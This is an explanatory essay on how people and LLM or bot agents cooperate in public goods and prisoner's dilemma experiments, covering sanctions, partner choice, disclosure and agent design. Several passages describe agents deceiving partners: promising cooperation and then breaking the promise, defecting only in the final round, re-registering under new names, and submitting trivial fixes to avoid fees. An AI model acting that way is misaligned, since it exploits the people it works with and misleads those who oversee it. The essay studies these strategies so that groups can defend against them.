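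Defection spread from neighbours in all three kinds of network. In the fixed networks, the odds that a cooperator would defect in the next round were an estimated 60 percent higher if one more of their five neighbours defected. Cooperation also spread, but apparently less strongly, since one more cooperating neighbour raised a defector's estimated odds of switching by only 18 percent. But Fowler and Christakis found that low and high contributions were equally influential, and Suri and Watts's free-riding and always-giving bots had effects in both directions. The evidence that selfishness is more contagious than cooperation is therefore mixed.

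In the networks that changed fastest, cooperation did not spread clearly until the fifth round, when fewer new links were forming. Jordan and colleagues suggest that people cooperated early on to attract new partners, whatever their current neighbours were doing. This fits with the finding that people who had just gained more neighbours were less influenced by how cooperative their neighbours were. Defection still spread in the early rounds, perhaps because cooperators wanted to retaliate at once and few had an immediate chance to break a link.

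These results concern only direct neighbours. The experiment also had no players with fixed behaviour, so a neighbour's defection may have been a response to something the person had done earlier. This makes one player's influence harder to isolate than in an experiment with bots.

Jordan and colleagues also describe three earlier experiments with fixed networks in which defection spread but cooperation did not. Participants could see what their neighbours earned, and defectors usually earned more. Seeing this may have discouraged people from copying cooperators. The other firms in the software example would be in a similar position if they could see how much the fourth firm was saving with its agent.

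### A chain that starts from an LLM agent

None of these experiments followed a chain of interactions that began with a selfish LLM agent. Harrell and Traeger used simple bots and tracked behaviour only as far as the next partner, and the studies of longer chains had no LLM agents. Research on tipping points doesn't answer the question either, because it mostly concerns conventions where people benefit from doing what others do. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* presents its claims about the longer-term consequences of mixed interactions as proposals that still need testing.

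An experiment could use chains of three people. The first would play with an LLM agent and then with the second, who would later play with the third. The third person would never have met the agent or anyone who had. Half the chains could begin with a selfish agent and half with one that contributed as much as an ordinary person. Each type of agent could be labelled as an AI in some chains and as a human in others. The experimenters would need to tell participants nothing about earlier games, so that the third person could initially copy only the second person's behaviour.

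Such an experiment would need many people, because influence probably shrinks at each step. Suppose the agent's selfishness makes the first person 15 percentage points less likely to cooperate with the second, and the effect shrinks to one-third of its size at each further step. The second person would be 5 points less likely to cooperate with the third. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference with one choice per person, researchers would need about 1,570 chains for each kind of agent. Detecting the effect one step further would take about 14,000 chains for each kind.

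Unlike a simple bot, an LLM agent could also spread selfishness by giving reasons for it. In the experiment by Møller and colleagues, excuses from an AI assistant lowered contributions for longer than its encouragement raised them. A person could repeat such an excuse to people who had never spoken to the assistant. The excuse might also pass from one person to the next more reliably than a low contribution, which others can interpret in many ways.

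Even if behaviour spreads only a short way from person to person, a self-interested agent could affect many people, because the same model can work in thousands of groups at once. A human free-rider who joins one project influences a few colleagues, who may carry a little of that influence into other groups. If thousands of firms used the same cost-cutting agent, many people would deal with it directly, and they could in turn influence many more.

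## Punishment and reward when some members are machines

In an ordinary public goods game, people can respond to a free-rider only by giving less, which also hurts the members who contribute. Peer punishment, in which a player pays to reduce another player's earnings, lets them target the free-rider alone. It has raised contributions in many human groups. It would work on a machine only if losing money changed what the machine does or what its owner tells it to do.

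### What happens when people can punish

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had 112 students play a public goods game in groups of four. Each player had 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. Each student played ten ordinary rounds and ten rounds with a second stage, in which players saw what each groupmate had given and could assign each of them up to ten punishment points. Each point took away 10 percent of the target's earnings from that round. The first point cost the punisher 1 token, but five points for the same person cost 9 tokens and ten cost 30.

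Purely selfish players would never buy a point, so the second stage should have made no difference. The table shows the average contributions.

| Groups | Without punishment, all rounds | Without punishment, last round | With punishment, all rounds | With punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled every round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same members throughout | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

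In the fixed groups, 82.5 percent of people gave all 20 tokens in the last round with punishment. In the last round without it, 53 percent of the same people gave nothing.

Among students who began with the ordinary game, contributions jumped in the first round with punishment, before anyone had been punished. Many people evidently expected others to punish, and they were right. In the fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, which took away about two-thirds of that round's earnings. Members of these groups who gave fewer than 20 tokens and were punished for it gave more in the next round in 89 percent of cases.

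The prospect of higher future earnings does not fully explain why people punished. In extra sessions, no two people met twice, so a punisher could not benefit from the target's later behaviour, yet the results hardly changed. Fehr and Gächter's later experiment with 240 people, whose data Fowler and Christakis used to trace cascades, also ruled out repeat meetings, and cooperation again depended on punishment.

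Fehr and Gächter think that people punish out of anger. They asked 33 other students to imagine meeting a groupmate who had given 2 tokens. The students reported more anger when the rest of the group had been more generous. Median anger on a seven-point scale was 6 if the rest had given between 14 and 18 tokens, and 4 if they had given between 3 and 7.

### How much punishment deters a free-rider

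Later experiments often use a simpler price for punishment. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), each punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the target.

Suppose three people each give 20 tokens and an agent gives nothing, which earns it 12 tokens more than contributing would. Four points would cancel this gain exactly. Five points would cost the agent 15 tokens, leaving it with 29 instead of the 32 it would have earned by contributing. More generally, a player who withholds *d* tokens gains 0.6*d*, and *P* points take away 3*P*. Punishment makes withholding unprofitable if

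3*P* > 0.6*d*, or *P* > *d*/5

The three contributors have 24 tokens each, so if one of them buys all five punishment points, she ends with 19. If the agent then gives 20 tokens in the next round, each contributor earns 8 more than before. The punisher recovers her 5 tokens and gains 3, while the other two gain 8 each without paying anything. Each contributor would therefore rather leave the punishing to someone else, which economists call second-order free-riding. In the last round, or in a group about to break up, the punisher gets nothing back.

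Punishment also destroys earnings. The five points cost the group 20 tokens, 5 from the punisher and 15 from the agent. If the agent contributes from then on, the group earns 12 tokens more per round and makes up the loss in two rounds. Fehr and Gächter found that punishment initially lowered group earnings by roughly 40 percent. By round 4, fixed groups were earning more than they had without punishment, but reshuffled groups took until round 9. A short project could end before the group recovers its losses.

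Punishing a bot that always gives zero would never recover its cost. If the three people kept buying five punishment points every round and split the cost, each would keep about 22.3 tokens, still slightly more than the 20 they would have if nobody contributed. With two such bots, the two remaining contributors would each have 16 tokens before punishing and would have to buy ten points between them. That would leave them with 11 each, so they would do better to stop both punishing and contributing.

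Punishment could still help a group that includes a fixed bot, because people could use it on each other. Three perfect matchers and one free-riding bot eventually give nothing without punishment, but the threat of it could let the three people hold each other to a high contribution and ignore the bot. They would have to accept a standard that the bot breaks in every round, and nobody seems to have tested whether people would do that.

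### When people punish contributors

The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment mostly punished people who gave too little. Herrmann and colleagues found that this is not true everywhere when they ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. The students stayed in fixed groups of four and played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In some cities, they punished those who gave at least as much as they did, which the researchers call antisocial punishment, about as harshly as they punished free-riders.

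The table gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in six of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment had no statistically significant effect on contributions in five of the 16 cities. Cities with more antisocial punishment, in which people punish those who gave at least as much as they did, had lower contributions, and so did groups within a city. An extra point of punishment for free-riders, averaged over the group, went with about half a token more in contributions. An extra point of antisocial punishment went with a fall of 1.3 tokens, even after the researchers allowed for differences between cities.

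Retaliation probably explains part of this. The more punishment people received in one round, the more they punished contributors in the next. They did not know who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law and in those where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. These are correlations among students from 16 cities, so they do not show what would happen if a country's courts improved.

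A self-interested agent that can punish could also have reasons to punish contributors. Each token it spends takes 3 from a groupmate, which puts it 2 tokens further ahead of that person. An agent that tries to maximise its own earnings would not pay for this advantage, but one whose owner judges it by whether it out-earns its groupmates might. An earnings-maximising agent could still retaliate in early rounds to discourage people from punishing it again. A group could prevent both kinds of punishment by letting people punish agents but not letting agents punish anyone, though it would then lose any help that well-behaved agents could give in enforcing contributions.

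### People move to groups with sanctions

Given these costs, people might avoid groups that allow punishment. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes an experiment that Gürerk first published in 2006 with Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach. The 84 participants played in seven populations of 12, and in each of 30 rounds they chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Each sanction token either gave another member 1 token or took away 3. *Corrupted by Reasoning* later used the same rules with LLM agents.

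Only 37 percent of people chose the sanctioning group in the first round. People who gave 5 tokens or fewer ended that round with an average of 30.2 tokens in the sanctioning group and 49.7 in the group without sanctions. But as contributions fell in the group without sanctions, free-riding there became less profitable. From round 5 onwards, high contributors in the sanctioning group earned more than free-riders in the other group. By the last round, 93 percent of people had chosen the sanctioning group, where they gave over 19 of their 20 tokens on average. In 27 percent of moves to the sanctioning group, people went from giving nothing to giving everything.

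Second-order free-riding, in which people leave punishment to others, did not undermine the sanctions. About 63 percent of people always punished someone in the round when they arrived, although they would have earned more by not doing so. Punishing also cost less as fewer members gave too little. In the last ten rounds, high contributors who punished earned only slightly less than those who did not, a difference of under 2 percent.

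The original experiment had only seven populations, so its result could have been luck. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated it with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Results from five of the laboratories met all the researchers' criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford, only 64 percent of people chose sanctions in the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw, members of the sanctioning group did not clearly earn more than the others. But they contributed much more in all seven laboratories. Every laboratory used the same price for a punishment token, so the replication does not show how expensive punishment can become before people leave the sanctioning group.

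An agent that maximised its earnings over many rounds should also end up contributing in the sanctioning group, because that eventually pays better. But when LLM agents played among themselves, some reasoning models contributed little even where sanctions were available.

### Why rewards do less than punishment

In Gürerk's experiment, each token of punishment a person received was associated with a contribution 0.44 tokens higher in the next round, while rewards had no clear effect. In a follow-up described in the same thesis, a group that could only punish did as well as one that could also reward, while contributions in a group that could only reward started fairly high and then fell to low levels.

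Part of the reason is that people mostly rewarded members who were already contributing, which did not change how the free-riders behaved. Rewards also cost more to keep up than threats of punishment. Suppose a reward costs the giver 1 token and adds 1 token to the recipient's earnings. The other three members would have to pay a selfish agent at least 12 tokens, say 13, in every round to make a contribution of 20 worthwhile. A believable threat of five punishment points costs them nothing as long as the agent contributes.

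Paying the agent could still benefit the other three members. When it contributes 20 tokens, they gain 24 between them, so they are 11 tokens better off after paying it 13, and the reward destroys no tokens. In the software example, the three firms could pay the fourth for every useful fix its agent submits. But each firm would again prefer the others to pay, and the payment would have to depend on the fixes, because an agent that received it regardless would have no reason to contribute.

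### What a machine responds to

People respond to disapproval as well as to losing money. Herrmann and colleagues cite evidence that low contributors can give more even after sanctions that cost them nothing, and suggest that shame may be part of the reason. The table compares people with three kinds of artificial member.

| Member | Response to a fine larger than the gain from free-riding | Response to disapproval alone |
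|---|---|---|
| Person | Usually gives more (tested in many experiments) | Can give more (tested) |
| Agent that maximises its payoff | Gives more (follows from the calculation) | None, unless it signals a later loss (follows from the calculation) |
| Bot that always gives zero | None (by design) | None (by design) |
| LLM agent | Depends on the model (tested among LLM agents) | Unknown in mixed groups |

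It is hard to predict how LLM agents will respond to punishment and reward because they do not reliably maximise anything. A fine might not change the behaviour of a model that ignores its own losses, as Qwen did in the collective-risk game. A complaint from a groupmate could affect an LLM agent even if it would lose nothing by ignoring it, because the complaint becomes part of the text the model responds to. A single sentence in the instructions was enough to change some models' contributions substantially. However, the owner's instructions could outweigh anything the groupmates write.

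A group must know whom to fine. Mutzner and colleagues showed people only the group's total, so even if the rules had allowed punishment, nobody could have targeted the bot. If a group identifies a free-rider only half the time, the fine must be twice as large to deter free-riding, more than 24 tokens instead of more than 12. At 3 tokens per point, this takes nine points instead of five. The group would also fine some contributors by mistake.

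A group could fine every member 13 tokens whenever the pot holds less than 80, which avoids having to identify anyone. A lone free-rider would then gain 12 tokens by withholding and lose 13 to the fine. This works only if all the members respond to money. If one member is a bot that always gives zero, the three contributors would pay the fine every round and end each round with 11 tokens apiece.

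The free-rider must also still be there to pay the fine. In the laboratory this is easy, because the fine comes out of earnings from the same round. Fehr and Gächter changed the order in which contributions appeared on the screen, so that players could not track a groupmate between rounds. In a real project, the fine may come months later, after the owner has replaced the agent with another under a new name. A deposit paid before the agent joins would solve this problem, as long as it exceeds what the agent could gain by free-riding.

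Finally, someone who can change the agent's behaviour must bear the loss. Deducting points from a program has no effect if its choices don't depend on points. But an owner who has to pay has a reason to change the agent's instructions or replace it. Fines can therefore work even when the agent is a fixed bot, though indirectly and with a delay. If the fourth firm in the software example had to pay more than it saved by withholding fixes, it could instruct its agent to submit some.

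These three conditions follow from how fines work. The experiments with people support the general mechanism, but they did not test what happens when an AI agent's identity can change or when its owner pays the fine.

### Whether people would punish a machine

A fine also requires people who are willing to impose it. In *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, participants expected bots to behave as if they wanted to earn money and avoid bans, because of how people program them, though they did not think bots actually had these wants. Someone with this view has a reason to think that punishing a bot could work.

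People may also care who loses the money when a machine is fined. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, varied what 1,198 people knew about where a machine's earnings went. People showed more concern for the machine's payoff, and reciprocated its behaviour more strongly, when they knew that a human would receive the money. Knowing that a selfish agent has an owner could therefore make people more willing to punish it, because the fine would reach someone responsible, or less willing, because the fine would take money from a person who did not make the choice.

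A lack of anger is another possible obstacle. If anger drives punishment, people who blame a machine less than a person may buy fewer points. After an AI had treated them unfairly, people also became less likely to punish another person. Even a small fall in willingness can make deterrence much less likely. Suppose deterrence requires five points and each willing person buys two, so all three people must take part. If each is willing with a probability of 80 percent, independently of the others, they reach five points 51 percent of the time. At 70 percent, they do so only 34 percent of the time.

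Makovi and colleagues (2025), whom Mutzner and colleagues cite for the term "machine penalty", ran the main experiment on sanctions between people and supposed machines. Punishment made people cooperate more with partners they believed to be machines, but still less than with partners they believed to be human. The gap closed only when players could both reward and punish. In Gürerk's human groups, by contrast, adding rewards to punishment did not clearly help.

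This result shows how people treat a supposed machine, not whether a self-interested agent would contribute more after a fine. The gap can also shrink because people cooperate less with each other, so a smaller gap is not always an improvement. The fair LLM agents tested by Wang and colleagues closed the gap without sanctions.

### One enforcer or many

A group can also give the power to punish to a single enforcer, such as a manager or the organisation that runs a shared platform. Members then don't have to wait for one another to act. With a return of 0.4, a fine of 0.65 tokens for every token withheld would be enough to make withholding unprofitable, since a player who gives nothing would gain 12 tokens but lose 13. The enforcer can put the fines back into the pot, whereas the usual peer punishment destroys the money. Members also have less opportunity to take revenge on each other. But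 they have to pay for the enforcer even when everyone contributes, and an incompetent or biased enforcer can harm the whole group.

Gürerk reports an experiment in which only a team's leader could reward or punish. At first, nearly all leaders chose rewards, and their teams did better than teams whose leaders could punish. Over time, cooperation collapsed in the teams with rewards, while contributions stayed high in those with punishment, and most leaders eventually chose to punish. Giving one person control of rewards was therefore not enough to sustain cooperation. However, the experiment did not compare teams with a leader to groups whose members punish each other.

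Lo Iacono and colleagues say researchers should test peer sanctions against alternatives, including centralised sanctions, when people can choose between them. Herrmann and colleagues see antisocial punishment as one reason why modern societies leave punishment to the state. But peer and centralised sanctions may work best together. Herrmann and colleagues found that people misused peer punishment less in countries with a stronger rule of law, so they suggest that informal sanctions work better where formal enforcement is effective.

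A central enforcer can also require owners to register their AI agents, pay a deposit and accept liability before the agents join, which individual members usually can't do. Its penalties don't depend on anyone being angry with a program. For example, the organisation hosting the software library could charge each firm a fee for any month in which neither its staff nor its agent submitted a fix.

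But an agent that minimised its owner's costs would find the cheapest way to avoid the fee. In the public goods game, every token in the pot is worth the same, so a player can avoid a fine only by making a real contribution. In the software library, the agent could submit a trivial fix each month, and someone would still have to judge whether the fix was worth anything.

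## Visibility, partner choice and the design of agents

A fine deters a free-rider only if someone imposes it and the free-rider responds to the loss. People can also protect themselves without fines, by helping only those who help them or by finding other partners. Developers, owners and regulators can try to make agents less likely to free-ride.

### Seeing who gave what

If players can see what each member gave and choose who receives their own contributions, they could give less to a free-rider alone instead of giving less to everyone.

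Suppose three perfect matchers have each been giving 8 tokens, and the fourth member is an agent that never gives. With a common pot, their contributions eventually fall to zero. Now suppose each person instead divides the 8 tokens equally among three accounts, one shared with each of the other members, and matches each partner separately. After the first round, people stop contributing to the accounts they share with the agent but still give 2.67 tokens to each of the other two people. Each person's total contribution falls to 5.33 tokens and stays there.

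When a group shares a common pot, a person who responds to a free-rider by giving less also hurts the contributors, even if everyone knows who the free-rider is. Showing individual contributions could then do more harm than good, as it may have done in Suri and Watts's games with free-riding bots. A group that publishes individual contributions therefore also needs a way for people to act on them, such as fines, separate accounts or a change of partners.

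A self-interested agent can get around visibility by building a good record and withholding at the end. In the collective-risk game run by Huynh and colleagues, every player saw what every other player had contributed, so a model that withheld only in the last round had a perfect record until it was too late for anyone to respond. Groups could cover the shortfall if their other members gave more than their fair share, so collecting a little extra before the final round is a simple protection.

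### Leaving a free-rider

In the largest experiment on bots and partner choice, *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) placed 1,024 people in 64 online networks of 16. In each of 30 rounds, a person either cooperated with all neighbours, paying 5 cents per neighbour so that each received 10, or defected against them all. People then saw what each neighbour had done, and everyone kept the same name throughout the game. After each round, the computer chose 5 percent of all pairs at random and let one member of each pair cut their tie or, if they had none, form one.

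A person with *n* neighbours, *c* of whom cooperate, earns the following amount in cents per round:

cooperator: 10*c* − 5*n*

defector: 10*c*

A cooperator with three cooperating neighbours and two defecting ones earns 5 cents, or 15 if she cuts her ties to the defectors. A defector with the same neighbours earns 30 cents, but only 10 if two of the three cooperators leave. Peer punishment costs the punisher money, but cutting a tie to a defector immediately raises a cooperator's earnings, so people have less reason to leave it to someone else to sanction defectors.

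In networks without bots, cooperation fell from 65.1 to 36.4 percent, even though people occasionally had chances to change partners. In other networks, Shirado and Christakis added 16 bots, each tied to a different person. In three conditions, the bots always cooperated and gave the person they were tied to an extra chance each round to change a tie with someone else, which the person could ignore. This raised the share of pairs that could change their ties from 5 to 16 percent. The three conditions differed in which ties the bots chose for these offers.

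| Bots | What each bot offered its neighbour | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Random | A chance to form or cut a tie with a random person | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Engaged | A new tie to someone who had just cooperated | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Disengaged | A chance to cut a tie to someone who had just defected | 60.4% | 79.4% |

In two further conditions, the bots offered no changes of partner and either always cooperated or played tit for tat. Cooperation declined much as it did without bots, so the bots' own cooperation can't explain the rise in the disengaged condition.

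The rise from 60.4 to 79.4 percent comes from eight of the 64 networks, with 128 people. The random bots are the best comparison, because they gave people as many chances to change their ties. These extra chances seem to have been enough to keep cooperation steady, and aiming them at defectors raised it. The rise may be exaggerated, since the networks with disengaged bots happened to start with the lowest cooperation. But they ended about 11 points above the average starting level of 68.2 percent.

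The engaged bots probably failed because they helped defectors connect to cooperators. Each new neighbour added 5 cents to the cost of cooperating, and people with more neighbours were less likely to cooperate unless those neighbours cooperated too.

In a second experiment, a single bot with five ties also raised cooperation, using a more flexible rule:

- If a person it was tied to had defected, the bot left and attached itself to a cooperator.
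- If the person had cooperated but had a defecting neighbour, the bot suggested cutting that tie.
- If all the person's neighbours had cooperated, the bot suggested adding another cooperator.

The bot eventually spent more than half its time making introductions, although the same approach had failed when the engaged bots used it from the start. A good rule may therefore matter more than a large number of bots. In the model by Fu and colleagues, too, cooperation was highest with an intermediate share of agents.

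Shirado and Christakis did not include any selfish bots, so they did not test whether people would abandon one. The disengaged rule should work well against an agent that defects openly. If that agent were the only defector in the network, the bots would offer each of its neighbours a chance to drop it after the first round. A cleverer agent that knew when the game would end could cooperate until just before then. An owner who controlled the bots could also have them steer people towards the owner's own agents.

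Partner choice also requires a benefit that people can withhold. In the software example, the three firms can stop working with the fourth, but its agent can still download every fix they publish. To exclude the fourth firm, they would have to make part of the library private, for instance by giving only contributing firms early access to new versions.

### Starting again under a new name

Individual feedback and partner choice both depend on people recognising a free-rider when they meet it again. An owner who can easily register an agent under a new name can erase its record.

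With Shirado and Christakis's payoffs, two partners who keep cooperating each earn 5 cents per round from their tie. A free-rider whose partner drops it after one round earns 10 cents once and then nothing. If the free-rider can return under a new name and find a trusting partner every round, it earns 10 cents per round, twice as much as an honest partner.

People could respond by cooperating only with newcomers who have already cooperated for one round. The free-rider would then have to spend 5 cents under each new name to earn 10 in the following round, a net average of 2.5 cents per round. Over ten rounds it would make 25 cents, while a partner who kept one name and always cooperated would make 40. But each honest newcomer would also lose 5 cents in the first round instead of earning 5. A refundable deposit would avoid this cost.

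LLM agents that rely on records may be easy to exploit in this way. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, each told to maximise its own points, in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In one arrangement, agents met new partners every round and saw what those partners had done in up to three previous rounds. The agents defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had just defected, so a free-rider would have a strong reason to erase its record. Surprisingly, they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history.

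This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a new name. The players in a game seem to have started together, so partners without a history would have appeared only in the first round, when agents may have been more willing to cooperate anyway. A better test would introduce newcomers halfway through the game.

Records are also easy to misread. Someone who stops helping a free-rider looks like a free-rider to anyone who sees only the latest choice. Tewolde and colleagues tried giving agents more context, including what their partners' earlier partners had done, but this did not increase cooperation. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* describes a mathematical model in which adding an artificial agent with a fixed strategy did increase cooperation, by helping a simulated population recognise when defection was justified.

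In a footnote, Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few uncooperative players could spoil a reputation system for everyone, because other players would have to judge each dispute correctly. They did not test this directly.

### Telling people that a partner is a machine

Requiring agents to identify themselves would warn people before they rely on one, but it could also make people cooperate less with helpful agents. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) measured this drop in cooperation in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, using the experiment with true and false labels mentioned earlier, in which 698 people played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma.

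The bots used a learning algorithm that rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished prolonged defection. People cooperated 46 percent of the time with bots and 41 percent with humans, whatever the researchers had told them about their partner. But people who believed their partner was a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less, which cancelled the bots' advantage.

People's first choices hardly depended on whether they believed their partner was a bot or a human. But in the second and third rounds, they were less likely to cooperate with a supposed bot than with a supposed human, whether or not the partner had just cooperated. The bots' learning may have made this worse, because their algorithm lowered its expectations of partners who often defected, which made the bots less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. The researchers told another 190 people that they would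 probably do better by treating the bot like a human, but this had almost no effect.

The result creates a conflict between honesty and cooperation. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people who deal with bots should decide whether bots may pass as human. But a bot can't ask for permission without revealing that it is a bot, so people would have to agree in advance on when to allow it.

Self-interested agents make such an agreement more dangerous. If bots were allowed to pass as human, free-riding bots could hide as well as helpful ones, and people would have no warning about either. But an unenforced disclosure rule gives dishonest owners an advantage, because they can keep the extra cooperation that honest owners lose. Even if every owner obeys the rule, people who learn that a partner is an AI still don't know whether it will contribute.

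Disclosure does not always reduce cooperation. Shirado and Christakis's disengaged bots also worked when people knew which neighbours were bots and which changes the bots had suggested. The bots mainly changed which people dealt with each other, so their success depended less on whether people wanted to cooperate with a machine.

### Selfish, cooperative and fair agents

People have also kept cooperating with some LLM agents that were disclosed as AI. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) describe their agents' design in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, an earlier version of their paper on selfish, cooperative and fair agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4 and differed only in a short persona description. The selfish agent was described as caring only about its own payoff, the cooperative agent as also wanting to raise its partner's, and the fair agent as caring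 about both but putting its own first. The instructions didn't tell any agent to cooperate or defect.

The 1,152 participants were students in China, with 144 in each of eight conditions. If both players cooperated, each earned 70 points, and if both defected, each earned 40. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator earned 10.

The table shows, in standard deviations, how much less people cooperated with each kind of agent than people in human pairs did with each other.

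| Agent | People knew it was a machine | People knew only that it might be one |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.11 (could be chance) | 0.07 (could be chance) |
| Cooperative | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Selfish | 0.97 | 0.46 |

With 144 people per condition, the true gap between fair agents and humans could still be about a third of a standard deviation. But fair agents clearly did better than the other agents when people knew they were dealing with machines.

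The payoffs help explain why an agent that always cooperates can do worse than a fair one. Defecting saves a person 30 points if the partner defects, but gains only 10 if the partner cooperates. With a reliably cooperative agent, people no longer have to fear losing 30 points, but they can still gain 10 by defecting. The cooperative agent's disadvantage was much smaller when people weren't sure their partner was a machine, so they may have felt freer to exploit a partner they knew was one. This could vary by country, since Karpus and colleagues found that Americans exploited cooperative agents more readily than Japanese participants did.

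Wang and colleagues argue that fair agents succeed because, like people, they are willing to cooperate but ready to stop when others don't. People cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke their promises. However, this pattern comes from combining three kinds of agent that also differed in other ways, so something other than broken promises may explain the fair agents' success. A fair agent also couldn't retaliate against a person who had failed to cooperate with it, because the two never met again. An experiment that changed only how often an agent broke its promises would be a better test.

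Participants who played with fair agents also expected more cooperation from other participants in their condition than people in human pairs did, by 0.65 standard deviations. The researchers call this a norm, but it is closer to Bicchieri's empirical expectation, because participants were asked what others would do. People tended to act on these expectations less when their partner was an agent.

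An owner can undo the fair design by rewriting the agent's persona. Talking to the agent might not reveal the change, because selfish agents agreed to cooperate about as often as people in human pairs did, then usually broke the agreement. The owner may have a financial reason to do this. To earn an average of 58 points, an agent that always defects needs only 45 percent of people to cooperate with it, while an agent that always cooperates needs 80 percent. If fewer than half of people cooperate with the cooperative agent, always defecting earns more even if nobody cooperates with the defecting agent.

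### Agents that copy people

An agent could instead be designed to make cooperation profitable for the people around it. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024, later published in *npj Complexity*) simulates players in groups of five, each of whom either puts one token in the pot or keeps it. Artificial agents replace some of each player's four groupmates. The players' strategies evolve over 10,000 generations, and those that earn more become more common.

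The model contains no human participants. The "human players" mentioned in *Can AI make society less selfish?*, Michigan State University's news release about the work, were also simulated.

Agents that always contributed raised the total but did not make players more willing to contribute, because a player still earned more by keeping the token. When players could decide how often the agents contributed, they made the agents contribute and kept their own tokens. This result depends on the agents, not the players, paying for the agents' contributions. When Fernández Domingos and colleagues had real people delegate their own money to agents, groups cooperated more.

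Players became more cooperative only when the agents copied them. If a player contributes one token and *m* agents copy the choice, the pot gains 1 + *m* tokens. With a marginal per capita return of 0.4, the player gets back 0.4 × (1 + *m*) tokens. With one copying agent, the player gets back 0.8 tokens and still loses by contributing. With two, the player gets back 1.2 and profits. This calculation applies Hintze and Adami's general condition to the four-player game from Zurich.

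In a real group with several people, an agent that makes only one contribution can't copy each person separately. It could copy their average, but each person would then have less influence over it. In a group of four with one agent and three people, an extra token from one person raises the agent's contribution by a third of a token, and the person gets back 0.53 tokens. With two agents and two people, the person gets back 0.8 tokens. Contributing would be profitable only if the group had one person and three agents.

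The experiments with people are consistent with this limit. Mutzner and colleagues found no sign that their matching bot raised contributions. Shirado and Christakis's tit-for-tat bots did copy individual people, but each person started with only one such bot among an average of 5.4 neighbours. Cooperating with all the neighbours cost about 27 cents, and the bot returned only 10 cents in the next round. A purely selfish player would gain by cooperating only if about half the neighbours were copying bots.

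Hintze and Adami also assume that agents copy players perfectly and without delay, and they suggest that a government could require this behaviour. An owner would still have a reason to break the rule. An agent that copied its partners in most rounds and withheld its contribution in the last would be hard to tell from an honest one until then.

### Agreements that make cooperation pay

CoopEval also tested arrangements that are meant to work even if every agent is selfish. With a mediator, players can let a program decide for them, following a rule announced in advance. With a contract, players agree that certain choices will trigger payments between them, much like a fine that goes to the other members. The agents proposed mediators or contracts, voted on them, and could decline to use the winning proposal.

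The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved across all four games. The last column comes from a simulation in which users switched to models that earned more.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After users switched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with their own records | 32% | Not tested |
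| New partners, with longer chains of records | 23% | Not tested |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Competition between models made cooperation even rarer unless there was repeated play, a mediator or a contract. Under these arrangements, cooperative models earned more, so competition favoured them. These safeguards therefore depend less on an owner's goodwill than giving an agent a fair persona does. But the experiment included no people, and mediators and contracts need someone to enforce them. Some models also failed to use an arrangement that would have benefited them. For example, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often didn't hand their decisions to the mediator.

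A selfish agent could still exploit a mediator in the four-player game. Suppose the mediator contributes 20 tokens for each member who joins, whether or not the others do. If the three people join, an agent that stays out and gives nothing ends with 44 tokens, compared with 32 if it joins. A stricter mediator could contribute only if all four join. The agent would then end with 20 tokens if it stayed out, so it would do better to join.

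A bot that never joins would leave the three people with 20 tokens each under the strict rule. They could earn 24 each by making a new agreement without it. But a selfish agent that expects them to do this has a reason to stay out too, because it would then end with 44 tokens.
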